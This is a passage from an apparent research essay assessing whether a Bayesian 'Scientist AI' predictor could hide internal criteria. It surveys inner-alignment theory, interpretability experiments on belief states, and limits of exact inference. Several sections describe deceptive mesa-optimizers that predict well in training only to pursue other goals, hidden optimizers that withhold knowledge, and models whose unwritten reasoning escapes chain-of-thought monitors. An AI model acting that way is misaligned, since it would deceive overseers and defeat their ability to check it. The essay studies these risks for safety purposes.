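The probability of starting with a is an internal criterion, because it affects which partial theory the network takes up first. Any value between 0 and one half is compatible with the posterior. At exactly 0 or one half, one route to x has probability zero, so the logarithm in the loss is undefined. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) treats such cases separately and shows that the probabilities of further steps are arbitrary at any partial object the network never reaches. It also notes that a softmax, the usual final operation that turns a network's scores into probabilities, can't produce an exact zero from finite scores.

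Whitammer and colleagues observed this freedom in trained networks. They used a grid where the network starts in one corner, moves one step at a time along either axis, and may stop anywhere, with the highest scores near the corners. They show two policies for an 8-by-8 grid that stop at each square in the right proportion. One mixes its moves depending on its position. The other, learned without a fixed backward policy, tends to make all its moves in one direction before turning to the other. They suspect that the second pattern arises because a constant choice between "continue" and "stop" is easier for a network to represent precisely. The route doesn't matter on this grid, but if they are right, training favored one of several equally correct policies because it was easier to represent, which the scores don't measure.

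### Putting the steps under the loss

Programmers can remove this freedom by fixing the backward probabilities in advance, which then determines the forward ones. Under the usual convention, every route into an object counts equally, so β is one half. Half the score of x passes through a and half through b, while the whole score of y passes through b. The flow is therefore 0.5 through a and 1.5 through b, for a total of 2. The network must choose a first with probability 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25, and go from b to y with probability 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.667.

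The same reasoning works in general. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) notes that each fixed backward policy has exactly one matching forward policy, and *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) proves it even where the building steps can run in circles. (Objects that nothing reaches remain an exception.)

However, the posterior doesn't determine which backward policy to fix. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) says that any choice works if it gives every route some probability, and that in practice people either make the policy uniform or train it along with the rest. A fixed policy still helps oversight, because an inspector can compare the network's steps with a published convention. But it can also slow training. On a 64-by-64 grid, Whitammer and colleagues found that networks that learned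 their backward policy converged much faster, and they suggest that it is easier to approach one of many solutions than a single prescribed one.

Writing theories as text, one word after another, doesn't remove the problem. There is only one way to build a given string from left to right, but one theory can have several strings, such as "a and b" and "b and a". If each string has a score of 1, the network builds x, the theory with two wordings, two thirds of the time. Restoring the even split means dividing the score of x between its two wordings, and choosing that division is the same as choosing β.

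Another approach is to apply a loss to every intermediate state and not only to whole sequences. *Detailed balance*, an older GFlowNet loss, has the network estimate a flow F(s) for each partial object s and penalizes any step from s to s′ for which the following equation fails:

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

A loss on every step catches some hidden inconsistencies. Suppose a network chooses a first with probability 0.25, so that a flow of 0.5 passes through a, but it estimates that flow at 0.1. The loss on that step is the square of ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or 2.59. A network whose estimates match its own steps incurs no penalty, whatever β it uses, because flows of β through a and 2 − β through b satisfy the equation everywhere. The loss therefore makes the steps consistent with one another, but it determines β only if the backward policy is also fixed.

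The two measures together determine every step probability and every flow. But these are also outputs, numbers the network returns when given a partial theory, and the layers that compute them are no more constrained than before. Scoring more of the steps increases how much the loss fixes, but it always leaves some of the computation free.

### Explanations in words

Bengio and colleagues rely on an ordinary-language version of this approach. The system computes its answer by averaging over the Explainer's latent statements using their stated probabilities, so the explanation isn't added afterwards. Training also sends corrections back through these statements, so they have to contribute to accurate predictions.

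In the coin example, suppose a network gives the coin of bias 0.2 a probability of 0.01, where the posterior is 0.112. Its estimate of tails falls from 0.399 to 0.353, so the guardrail, whose threshold is 0.37, allows the harmful action. If the loss covers only the toss, the excess log loss is 0.0046, which is small enough to miss. If the loss also covers the statement "this is the coin of bias 0.2", the error on that statement adds 0.175, or 38 times as much. The network can't avoid this penalty by stating the correct 0.112 in its explanation, because averaging over the coins would then give 0.399 instead of its estimate of 0.353. Bengio and colleagues argue on these grounds that a rationale that merely looks plausible will be inconsistent with the other probabilities, and that J will penalize the inconsistency.

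This is a substantial gain, and it applies to any belief that the network can put into words. It does not extend to the Explainer's choice of statements. Let z be any latent statement. By the rules of probability,

P(heads) = P(z) × P(heads | z) + P(not z) × P(heads | not z)

If z is "the bias is 0.8", the sum is 0.449 × 0.8 + 0.551 × 0.439 ≈ 0.601. If z is "the bias is 0.2", it is 0.112 × 0.2 + 0.888 × 0.652 ≈ 0.601. If z is "it rained in Montreal yesterday", both conditional probabilities are 0.601, so the sum is also 0.601. Once the Predictor's probabilities are exact, an Explainer that proposes only irrelevant statements gives the same answers as one that proposes the most revealing ones.

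Two things limit this freedom in practice. The design requires the Explainer to include the truth of any claim in the query. Also, when the loss is above its minimum, informative statements improve accuracy, so training tends to favor them. Still, the lack of alarming statements in an explanation is weak evidence that the network computed nothing alarming.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a network to reveal what it has inferred. In the standard example, from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a network predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the predicted picture looks normal. The network may have inferred that the diamond is gone, but it was trained only to predict pictures.

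Scientist AI has an advantage here, because anyone can ask it directly how probable it is that the diamond is in the vault. If J covers that query, a noncommittal answer raises the loss, and a confident false one raises it far more. This assumes that J can score statements about things no camera records, and nobody has yet built such a J. According to the published summary of Bengio's recorded talk, the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie". At the minimum of the loss, it could neither withhold knowledge nor lie on any query that J covers, so any knowledge it withholds must be knowledge that none of those queries express.

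Bengio and colleagues accept that such knowledge could exist in internal representations that never surface through the Explainer. They also list a hidden optimizer as a remaining concern, but argue that it could do harm in only two ways. Either its goals show up in explanations, where people can find them, or it has to maintain a consistent pattern of wrong answers, which raises the loss.

They distinguish this case from one in which the posterior itself contains a model of a hostile agent. If there is evidence that such an agent exists, the Predictor's output should reflect this, which raises the estimated risk and makes the guardrail more cautious. A hostile process in the weights that hides its own effects is instead a departure from the posterior.

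The reply is sound for harm caused through the answers, but it gives up the claim about internals. An optimizer whose answers are all correct fits neither description, and the argument does not rule it out. This part of the argument therefore does not fully support the title of LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper. It supports the narrower claim that no agenda can affect an answer at the minimum of the loss.

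### The training objective and a learned one

Researchers have studied this gap since 2019 in a separate literature on *inner alignment*, mostly for systems that act rather than for predictors. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms. The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects a network, which for the Predictor is J. Sometimes the resulting network itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a criterion represented inside it. The paper's term for such a network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its criterion is the *mesa-objective*. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

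By this definition, nobody can tell from behavior alone whether something is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and co-authors summarize the relation between the objectives in two lines, in which θ stands for the network's weights and π for its behavior:

θ* = the θ for which E[ O_base(π_θ) ] is highest

π_θ = the π for which E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ] is highest

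The learned objective, O_mesa, doesn't appear in the first line. Training ranks weights by the behavior they produce, so it can't distinguish between two learned objectives that produce the same behavior.

One example is a machine that earns reward when a lamp is lit. Pressing a button lights the lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else does. A network that wants as many button presses as possible and one that wants as much light as possible will both press the button as often as they can. The training record shows that the reward arrives with the light rather than the press, but this doesn't help distinguish the networks because they behave identically. Richer data alone may therefore not settle which objective a network has learned.

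The comparison with the Predictor only partly holds. The two lamp networks behave differently once they enter a room with a second switch, and most of the 2019 paper by Hubinger and co-authors is about this kind of divergence outside the training environment. J, as Bengio and colleagues specify it, covers every query on its list, so at its minimum a learned objective has to give the posterior's answer to all of them. The ideal J therefore removes the main danger the 2019 paper describes, though a practical J, estimated from a sample of queries, removes less of it.

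They also gave a reason to expect networks to develop searches of their own. Suppose a network faces N kinds of task that each need a different solution. Training has a total budget P of optimizing effort, measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. It can spend f(x) of the budget on giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching by itself, and divide the remainder among the N kinds of task. The effort that reaches each task is then

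(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

This is greatest where the slope of f equals N. For example, if f(x) is x², the best x is N/2, as long as the budget allows it. The more varied the tasks, the more useful it is to let the network search for itself. Hubinger and co-authors call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. But a system meant to answer any question that language can express faces tasks about as varied as possible.

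### Why prediction may be the easiest case

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) later applied this analysis to predictors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* and reached a fairly hopeful view. They listed nine things a large language model might be on the inside, then set aside four that they thought would stop working at high levels of ability, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb. The remaining five include a straightforward model of the world, an agent that tries to lower its own prediction loss, and a *deceptive* agent, which predicts well during training only because this helps it reach some other goal later. Any of these five could predict well. They expect that only inspecting networks can show how a model gets from its understanding of the world to its predictions.

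They nevertheless call prediction the easiest inner alignment problem they know of among approaches that could be both safe and competitive. Their argument compares how much information honest and deceptive networks must store. Any capable network needs a detailed model of the world, but an honest one must also store the goal its designers intended. A goal like "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal of information to specify. A deceptive network can store a much simpler goal and work out during training what its overseers want, so a training method that favors simple solutions may favor deception. But if the intended goal is prediction, an honest network has almost nothing to store beyond its model of the world, so it is at little or no disadvantage.

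A predictor also needs some idea of how its data came about, which Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors call its "camera". For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into a training set. The network has to extend that idea to new cases, and "whatever brings the most power" might be a compact way of doing so. They suggest collecting data as simply as possible, so that an accurate account of the process stays short. The Scientist AI dataset records who said what, where and when, so it makes explicit much of what a language model has to guess. This could plausibly help, but nobody has measured whether it does.

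Two other considerations support the same conclusion. In prediction, a network only has to give one good answer at a time, and it isn't directly rewarded for long-term plans. It also has less reason than in most tasks to learn about its own situation, which a deceptive agent would have to understand. A reader of the online version disputed this last point, arguing that developers curate their datasets more and more carefully, and that knowing how they do it helps a network predict the data. Hubinger's group had already granted that such knowledge improves prediction, and claimed only that it matters less there than in most other tasks.

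This argument is about which of many equally accurate networks training is likely to find, and it does not follow from the loss. It makes a network whose internal criteria match the true posterior more likely, but it does not rule out the others.

The same work also gives a reason to doubt the bold conclusion. Hubinger and his co-authors think that any practical, competent predictor probably has to contain some kind of optimizer. A network forecasting what will appear on an internet forum tomorrow can't model the entire world, so it has to select which parts to model with its limited computation. Doing this well probably requires an internal search for good ways to use that computation. The search would need a criterion for comparing them, which is the kind of criterion the proposal stood for in the coin example. This criterion may concern only the network's own workings, and Hubinger and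 his co-authors think it might be possible to align. But it would still be different from the posterior, even in a network that predicts as well as it can.

### When identical answers are not enough

If two networks give the same answer to every query and affect the world only through their answers, a deployed system behaves the same with either one. Their internal differences then can't cause harm, so the proponents are right to judge a Predictor by its answers under these conditions. The conditions can fail in a few ways.

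Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Making inner alignment as easy as possible*, the online version of one chapter of the 2023 work, that a network whose predictions are exactly right might still search for a program to solve part of its task, and in doing so find and run a misaligned one. They add that a predictor, unlike an aligned agent, has no reason to avoid this. As long as every answer stays correct, such a program could affect the world only by some other route, such as a flaw in the computer it runs on. The danger is therefore remote for a system that returns one number and keeps no memory, but the loss does not rule it out.

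Two networks that give the same answers can give different ones after the same further training. For example, one tiny network returns its input unchanged by multiplying it by a single weight, 1, and another does so by multiplying it by 10 and then by 0.1. If each takes a training step of size 0.01 toward a higher answer at the input 1, every weight changes in proportion to its effect on the answer. The first network's weight becomes 1.01, and the second network's weights become 10.001 and 0.2. At the input 1, the first network now returns 1.01 and the second returns 2.00.

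Many training runs add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which would distinguish these two networks because their sums are 1 and about 100. But the penalty favors small weights rather than criteria that match the true posterior, and it generally moves the minimum of the loss away from that posterior.

For large networks, Hubinger's group describes a more worrying version of the same effect. A network that predicts people well has to contain some machinery for planning, because people plan. If developers then train it by reinforcement learning to be helpful, the quickest improvement might be to use that machinery to choose the network's own outputs instead of to model someone else. Bengio and colleagues forbid training of this kind for the Predictor, so the danger arises only if somebody retrains the finished weights for another purpose. They also rule out starting the Predictor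 from an existing language model's weights, although they suggest doing so in experiments, for comparison. A Predictor made that way would begin with whatever criteria its first training had left in it, and minimizing J would favor removing only those that change an answer.

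## What experiments find inside networks that predict well

The loss leaves much of a network's internal computation undetermined, so only experiments can show what training produces there. Researchers have looked inside predictors ranging from networks with under three million weights to language models with well over ten billion. Most are *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer passes a sequence of symbols through a stack of layers, and a mechanism called *attention* lets each position use information from earlier positions.

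None of these networks is a Scientist AI, since none was trained on J and their data does not separate claims from facts. But the smaller ones resemble the ideal case in one respect, because their designers trained them with log loss on simulated sequences. The loss is therefore lowest at a posterior prediction that a short program can calculate, so researchers can compare the network's internals with the exact posterior.

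### Reading a posterior off the activations

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers fit to estimate some quantity from the activations. They often report its fit as R², which is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always giving the quantity's average.

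Many of these experiments use data from a *hidden Markov model*, a machine with a few hidden states that emits a symbol each time it moves from one state to the next. An observer who sees only the symbols can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the hidden states, called the *belief state*, after each symbol. The three coins are a special case in which the hidden state never changes, and the belief state after heads, heads, tails is 0.112, 0.439 and 0.449.

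A belief state can contain more than the next prediction requires. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a machine that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 1, 0 can't tell which of the two was the random bit. Both observers consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. But the first is certain that the symbol after that will be 0, while the second gives this a probability of one in four. An observer who kept only the prediction for the next symbol would therefore be worse at predicting the one after it.

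This is a strong reason to expect a network with a running memory to store the whole belief state. The reason is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at every earlier symbol and could compute each prediction from scratch.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the output of a machine with three hidden states. A belief state gives each hidden state a probability, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. This machine's belief states form a fractal there, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. A linear probe on the 64 activations after the last layer reproduced the fractal closely. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell along with the loss. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting the probe, the probe put every input at the center of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting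 procedure.

The fractal alone is limited evidence, because for this machine the belief state and the next-symbol probabilities carry the same information, so any network that predicts well must contain that information somewhere near the output. Their other machine is a better test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next prediction. No single layer contained all the belief states, but the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need for its next prediction, as the researchers expected from the theory of optimal prediction.

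Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found the same kind of structure in six publicly available language models that they had not trained for the task. They gave each language model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. After enough letters, a linear probe could recover the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model. They chose hidden Markov models that the language models predicted well, so the result is little evidence about what a language model contains when it predicts badly.

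These results are good evidence for the proponents' side, because they show that a loss that scores only the next symbol can lead to something very like a posterior inside the network. However, the machines are tiny. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief state for ordinary language would have more dimensions than the network has room for, so a transformer could store it only in compressed form. It is an open question what such a network keeps and what it discards, and whatever determines this is an internal criterion.

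### Information that a network contains but may not use

A successful probe shows that someone can calculate the posterior from the activations. The network itself need not do so. The network that looks up its answer in a table, for instance, has to keep track only of the numbers of heads and tails. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the posteriors of the 0.8 coin and the 0.2 coin is

ln(P(0.8 | data) ÷ P(0.2 | data)) = (heads − tails) × ln 4

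After heads, heads, tails, this log ratio is ln 4, which agrees with the posteriors of 0.449 and 0.112. The log ratios involving the fair coin are also weighted sums of the two counts. A linear probe would therefore perfectly recover the relative plausibility of all three coins, even though the network does not represent the coins themselves.

Conversely, a network can answer perfectly while a linear probe fails. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It exactly solves the task with the two random bits, but its activations don't represent the belief states linearly. The minimum of the loss therefore doesn't require linear belief states, although training tends to produce them.

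Balcells and colleagues found that their language models' outputs used only part of the information in the models' activations. The largest model they tested predicted about as well as a forecaster that uses only the last few letters, typically three to five, even though its activations encoded the belief state with high accuracy. For most combinations of model and machine, an additional readout trained on the activations gave better predictions than the model's own output.

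To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change it. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tried this on several language models in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*. They gave the models up to eight words labeled "positive" or "negative" and had them label another word, a task simple enough to calculate the exact posterior. In four of the five models they compared, one direction in the last layer correlated with the uncertainty of the exact posterior at about 0.65 to 0.80. In the fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the correlation was 0.03.

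Agarwal and colleagues then erased the corresponding direction from five layers of Pythia-410M, a small language model, which reduced the direction's correlation with the model's uncertainty from 0.27 to 0.07. The accuracy of the model's stated uncertainty changed by less than 1 percent, and erasing a randomly chosen direction improved it slightly. If the model had relied on the erased direction, its answers should have become much worse. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects the calculation but does not carry it out. They also raise the possibility that the model spreads its uncertainty over many directions, so that erasing one does little harm. The experiment rules out a single bottleneck but does not show what the model uses instead.

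### Overwriting a belief

A more direct test is *patching*. The researcher runs a network on one sequence, overwrites the activations that encode its belief with the values they take on another sequence, and checks whether the prediction changes accordingly.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, patched a transformer trained on two simulated agents, each of which responds to the other's last action. Linear probes recovered the belief state for each agent from separate parts of the activations, with an R² of at least 0.992. Overwriting the belief about one agent moved the network's predictions about 98 percent of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered beliefs. At 100 percent, the patched network would be as accurate as an unpatched one. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that these activations control the network's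 predictions. However, this kind of patching did not work on some of the processes they tried.

Even a successful patch can be interpreted in more than one way. In the lookup-table network for the coin, overwriting two heads and one tail with one head and two tails changes the answer from 0.601 to 0.399, the exact posterior prediction for the new tosses. The table passes the test because the counts determine the posterior. When Ehrlich and colleagues overwrote a belief only partly, the prediction fell between those for the original belief and the replacement. A lookup table has no entry for one and a half heads, so this result suggests that their network had learned a continuous rule from beliefs to predictions.

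The same study gives a reason why a network might organize its beliefs this way. Tracking two agents jointly requires a probability for every combination of their states. If each agent has three hidden states and three possible actions, the joint belief takes up to 26 numbers. When the agents' starting states are independent, the beliefs about the two agents stay independent given everything seen so far, and 10 numbers are enough. The transformers used this smaller representation. But merging some of the symbols in the data can destroy the independence, and the exact posterior may then need more numbers. A network without room for them would have to approximate the posterior, and keeping the beliefs separate would be a convenient way to do so.

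Patching has also succeeded in larger models. Balcells and colleagues overwrote the belief states in their language models and found that predictions stayed about as accurate when the new values were appropriate, but became much worse when the values came from an unrelated belief. Their test still used artificial letter sequences. For natural text, nobody knows the exact posterior, so researchers must first find something that looks like a belief state. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalents. Of 13 promising groups, only one both carried predictive information and responded strongly to steering. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

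*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a standard for claims about a network's internal states, based on the distinction between information that can be read from the network and information the network uses. A proposed state must predict how the process moves from state to state in new data, and changing it must alter the network's output in the expected way.

All of these interventions test whether a belief affects the answer. The kind of internal criterion that matters most for Scientist AI operates earlier and determines which hypotheses get a belief at all. The machines in the small-network studies have so few hidden states that a network doesn't need to leave any out. Their results therefore can't show how a network would choose among more theories than it could examine.

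### Tracing a calculation in small transformers

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), tries to trace the whole calculation. In one task, a transformer with 2.67 million weights is given pairs from a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and predicts the output matched with the next input. There are about 2.4 billion billion possible matchings, and training never repeated one, so the network couldn't memorize them. The uncertainty in its predictions differed from that of the exact posterior by only 0.003 bits on average.

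Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages of computation. The first layer gives different inputs nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps them from interfering. In the middle layers, attention narrows to the possibilities that the evidence still allows. The last layers make the probabilities more precise and keep improving late in training, when the attention patterns have almost stopped changing. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, and removing one attention unit in the first layer did more damage than removing any other unit.

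These removals show that the network needs its parts, but a simpler account of what those parts do is also possible. The exact posterior for this task divides the probability equally among the outputs that have not appeared yet. If 15 pairs are known, each of the five remaining outputs gets 0.2. A network can compute this by tracking which of the 20 outputs have appeared, without representing any complete matching. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar point to explain why an *LSTM*, an older kind of network with a fixed-size memory, does almost as well as a transformer. The average error in their comparison was 0.007 bits for a transformer, 0.009 for an LSTM and 0.010 for *Mamba*, a newer architecture that continually updates an internal memory and doesn't use attention.

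Their other main task is harder to shortcut. Each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states, whose description the network receives at the start. A transformer built for this task came within 0.000075 bits of the exact uncertainty. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the network had to predict the next symbol or the hidden state. If it was the hidden state, the posterior was the network's required output, and finding it near the last layer is unsurprising.)

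In a comparison with a different transformer, Mamba was more accurate, with an average error of 0.024 bits compared with the transformer's 0.049, although the researchers found that it works by a quite different mechanism. Mamba's last layer sorted inputs into five clusters, one for each hidden state, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that both architectures form a similar map of beliefs. A linear probe for uncertainty on that layer reached an R² of only 0.40, so a network's answers can follow the posterior closely even when a probe recovers little from its layers.

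In a variation directly relevant to the critics' objection, the researchers trained a second transformer with attention switched off in its top two layers, then tested both networks on sequences longer than the 20 steps used in training.

| Average error in uncertainty, in bits | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |

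The second network learned a method that breaks down soon after 20 steps, although at the training length both networks stay within 0.002 bits of the exact posterior's uncertainty. Its error at that length is already about 21 times the first network's, but the difference is too small in bits to suggest how differently the two behave later. Someone looking only at these errors might consider both networks Bayesian.

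### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Other experiments begin with a law that researchers expect a network to discover. The usual example is Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler could already predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, and Newton later explained those shapes by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would resemble Kepler or Newton.

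Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, using 1 percent of the correct force values for our own solar system. Its force predictions were poor, although this should have been an easy extension if its position predictions relied on Newton's law.

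To find out what law the network was following, Vafa and colleagues gave it further training on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's formula is

F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not mention distance at all. A comparison model that received the correct masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

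This result comes from an *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a network learns. Researchers train the network on many small invented datasets in which the output depends only on the true state of the system, such as the position of the pieces on a game board. They then check whether new inputs with the same state get the same answer and whether those with different states tend to get different ones. Vafa and colleagues chose this method partly because ordinary probes can't show which description of the state a network uses when several can be read off its activations.

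Results from the board game Othello suggest that networks learn which next moves are legal rather than the full state of the board. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose legal moves about 90 percent of the time. But on the test of distinguishing different boards, where 1 is a perfect score, it scored 0.624, while a transformer without that training scored 0.843. The trained networks tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. Grouping boards this way is sensible for the original task, because predicting the next move requires only the legal moves, but it fails when a new task depends on the rest of the board.

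Despite this evidence, the orbit network's predictions may still have matched the posterior. Kepler's ellipses predict orbits as well as Newton's force does when each planet responds only to its sun, as in these simulations. The network may have computed the same predictions in a different way, like the proposal that ranked the coins backwards. The further training also changed the weights, so a poor force law afterwards doesn't prove that the original network had no trace of Newton's.

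*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which responds to this experiment, supports the idea of two routes. It reports that transformers given a long stretch of an orbit learn a Keplerian model based on the orbit's overall shape, while those given a short stretch learn a Newtonian model based on local forces. It also identifies design choices that help a network learn the Newtonian model. So choosing how much of an orbit to give a network can determine which model it uses internally, even if both models predict the orbits well.

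### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) studies a simpler case, in which each network draws a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. This removes any doubt about whether the outputs match.

Kumar and colleagues compare networks that produce the same picture of a skull. In a network found by open-ended evolutionary search, the internal representations reflect the skull's symmetry, and changing a weight alters the picture in an orderly way. Ordinary training usually produces a network that handles the two halves through separate, unrelated pathways, which also interfere with each other. This network doesn't represent the symmetry internally, even though its output is symmetric. They call such a representation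 *fractured* and *entangled*.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them. If developers later adjusted a fractured Predictor, correcting one answer might not change the related answers that an outsider would expect to change with it.

It is uncertain whether large models are like this. Kumar and colleagues argue only that it is possible in principle and that the skull network is a useful model of the question. A network that draws one picture gains little from a reusable principle, whereas a Predictor that must answer a huge range of queries would save capacity by storing each principle once. Training produced such a saving in the transformers that kept separate, reusable beliefs about each agent.

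### Reasoning that models do not write down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading this reasoning would be a far easier way to find a model's criteria than probing activations, if it reliably included them. It is often informative. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought catch misbehavior better than those that see only its actions, and that longer chains are usually easier to monitor. It describes leading models as generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

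This depends on models reasoning in writing, which they increasingly don't have to do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control the contents of one. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

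The finding about perplexity is particularly relevant because perplexity is e raised to the power of the average log loss. The lowest possible expected log loss for the fourth coin toss, 0.673, corresponds to a perplexity of 1.96. A model with lower perplexity is closer to the minimum of its training loss, so this evidence suggests that moving toward the minimum makes a language model better at reasoning internally, where nobody can read the steps. A LessWrong post from December 2026, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this relationship and calls on all leading developers to publish their figures. However, a correlation across models can't fully separate the effect of better prediction from other improvements made at the same time.

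Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, has seen a similar trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some of these changes came faster than the institute had anticipated.

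These studies concern language models that developers trained further to act and to please users. The Scientist AI design forbids such training, so the findings about control over written reasoning may not carry over to a Predictor. The findings about unwritten reasoning are harder to dismiss, because a Predictor writes no chain of thought before it returns a probability, so all its reasoning within a single query is unwritten. The Explainer's statements, which J is supposed to score, can reveal what the Predictor assigns high probability. Researchers would still need probes and interventions to learn how it computed those probabilities, and would have to use them on a network far larger than those for which they can calculate the exact posterior.

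## What a low but nonzero loss still permits

No real network will reach the minimum of its loss. Above that minimum, an internal criterion that differs from the posterior can change the network's answers. How much harm it can do depends on how large the excess loss is and which queries it comes from.

### Where the excess loss comes from

A network can miss the minimum because no setting of its weights expresses the posterior, because training supplies too few examples, or because the optimizer fails to find the best weights. The excess loss is the sum of these shortfalls:

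excess loss = (L_best − L_min) + (L_sample − L_best) + (L_trained − L_sample)

L_min is the expected loss of the true posterior, and L_best is the lowest expected loss that any setting of the weights achieves. L_sample is the expected loss of the setting that best fits the training examples, and L_trained is the expected loss of the network that training produces.

Suppose a network for the coin can store only one number, the lead of heads over tails. The lead is 1 after a single head, after two heads and a tail, and after three heads and two tails, but the exact probabilities of heads on the next toss are 0.620, 0.601 and 0.581. The network has to output the same probability in all three cases, however long it is trained.

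The number of examples matters even when the network is large enough. If a network learned its answer for heads, heads, tails purely by counting outcomes in the n simulated runs that produced that sequence, its average excess log loss would be roughly 1/(2n). Reducing that to 0.001 takes about 500 occurrences, or about 5,300 simulated runs, since the sequence appears in 9.5 percent of them. Thirty tosses can produce more than a billion sequences, so a network has to generalize from similar ones.

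Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 how an optimizer's search over theories can fail. It can miss a whole group of good theories, or find the group and get the details wrong. They would give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed to reduce the risk of missing a group, though it could still miss groups no one has thought of. For errors of detail, they rely on methods that estimate how far off a network is. They call the remaining doubt "computational uncertainty" because more computation would reduce it without any new data.

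The 2025 plan has the system generate its own examples, so more computing power could in principle shrink all three shortfalls. But for some queries, no network of practical size can express the posterior.

### Queries that stay out of reach

A *Bayesian network* (which need not involve a neural network) is a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends directly on a few others, as wet grass depends on rain and sprinklers. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If some of those problems have no fast solution, as researchers usually assume, then no method can compute the exact probabilities quickly in every case.

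To see why, take three switches, each on or off with probability one half. A lamp lights if two conditions hold: the first or second switch is on, and the first is off or the third is on. Four of the eight settings light the lamp, so it lights with probability 0.5. With n switches and an arbitrary list of such conditions, computing this probability means counting the settings that satisfy every condition. Even deciding whether any setting does is NP-hard.

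Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard. If a fast method could estimate any conditional probability with an error below one half, we could use it to solve the puzzle. We would estimate the probability that the first switch is on, given that the lamp is lit, and round it to "on" or "off". The error is too small for rounding to pick an impossible position, so if the puzzle has a solution, some solution has the switch in that position. We would then fix the switch there and repeat the process for the next one. If the positions chosen after n estimates don't light the lamp, no positions can. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* cites both results and concludes that the only option is to simplify the problem.

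The same limit applies to amortized inference, because a trained network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic per query. If a network of modest size answered all such queries correctly, it would be a fast method for solving the puzzles.

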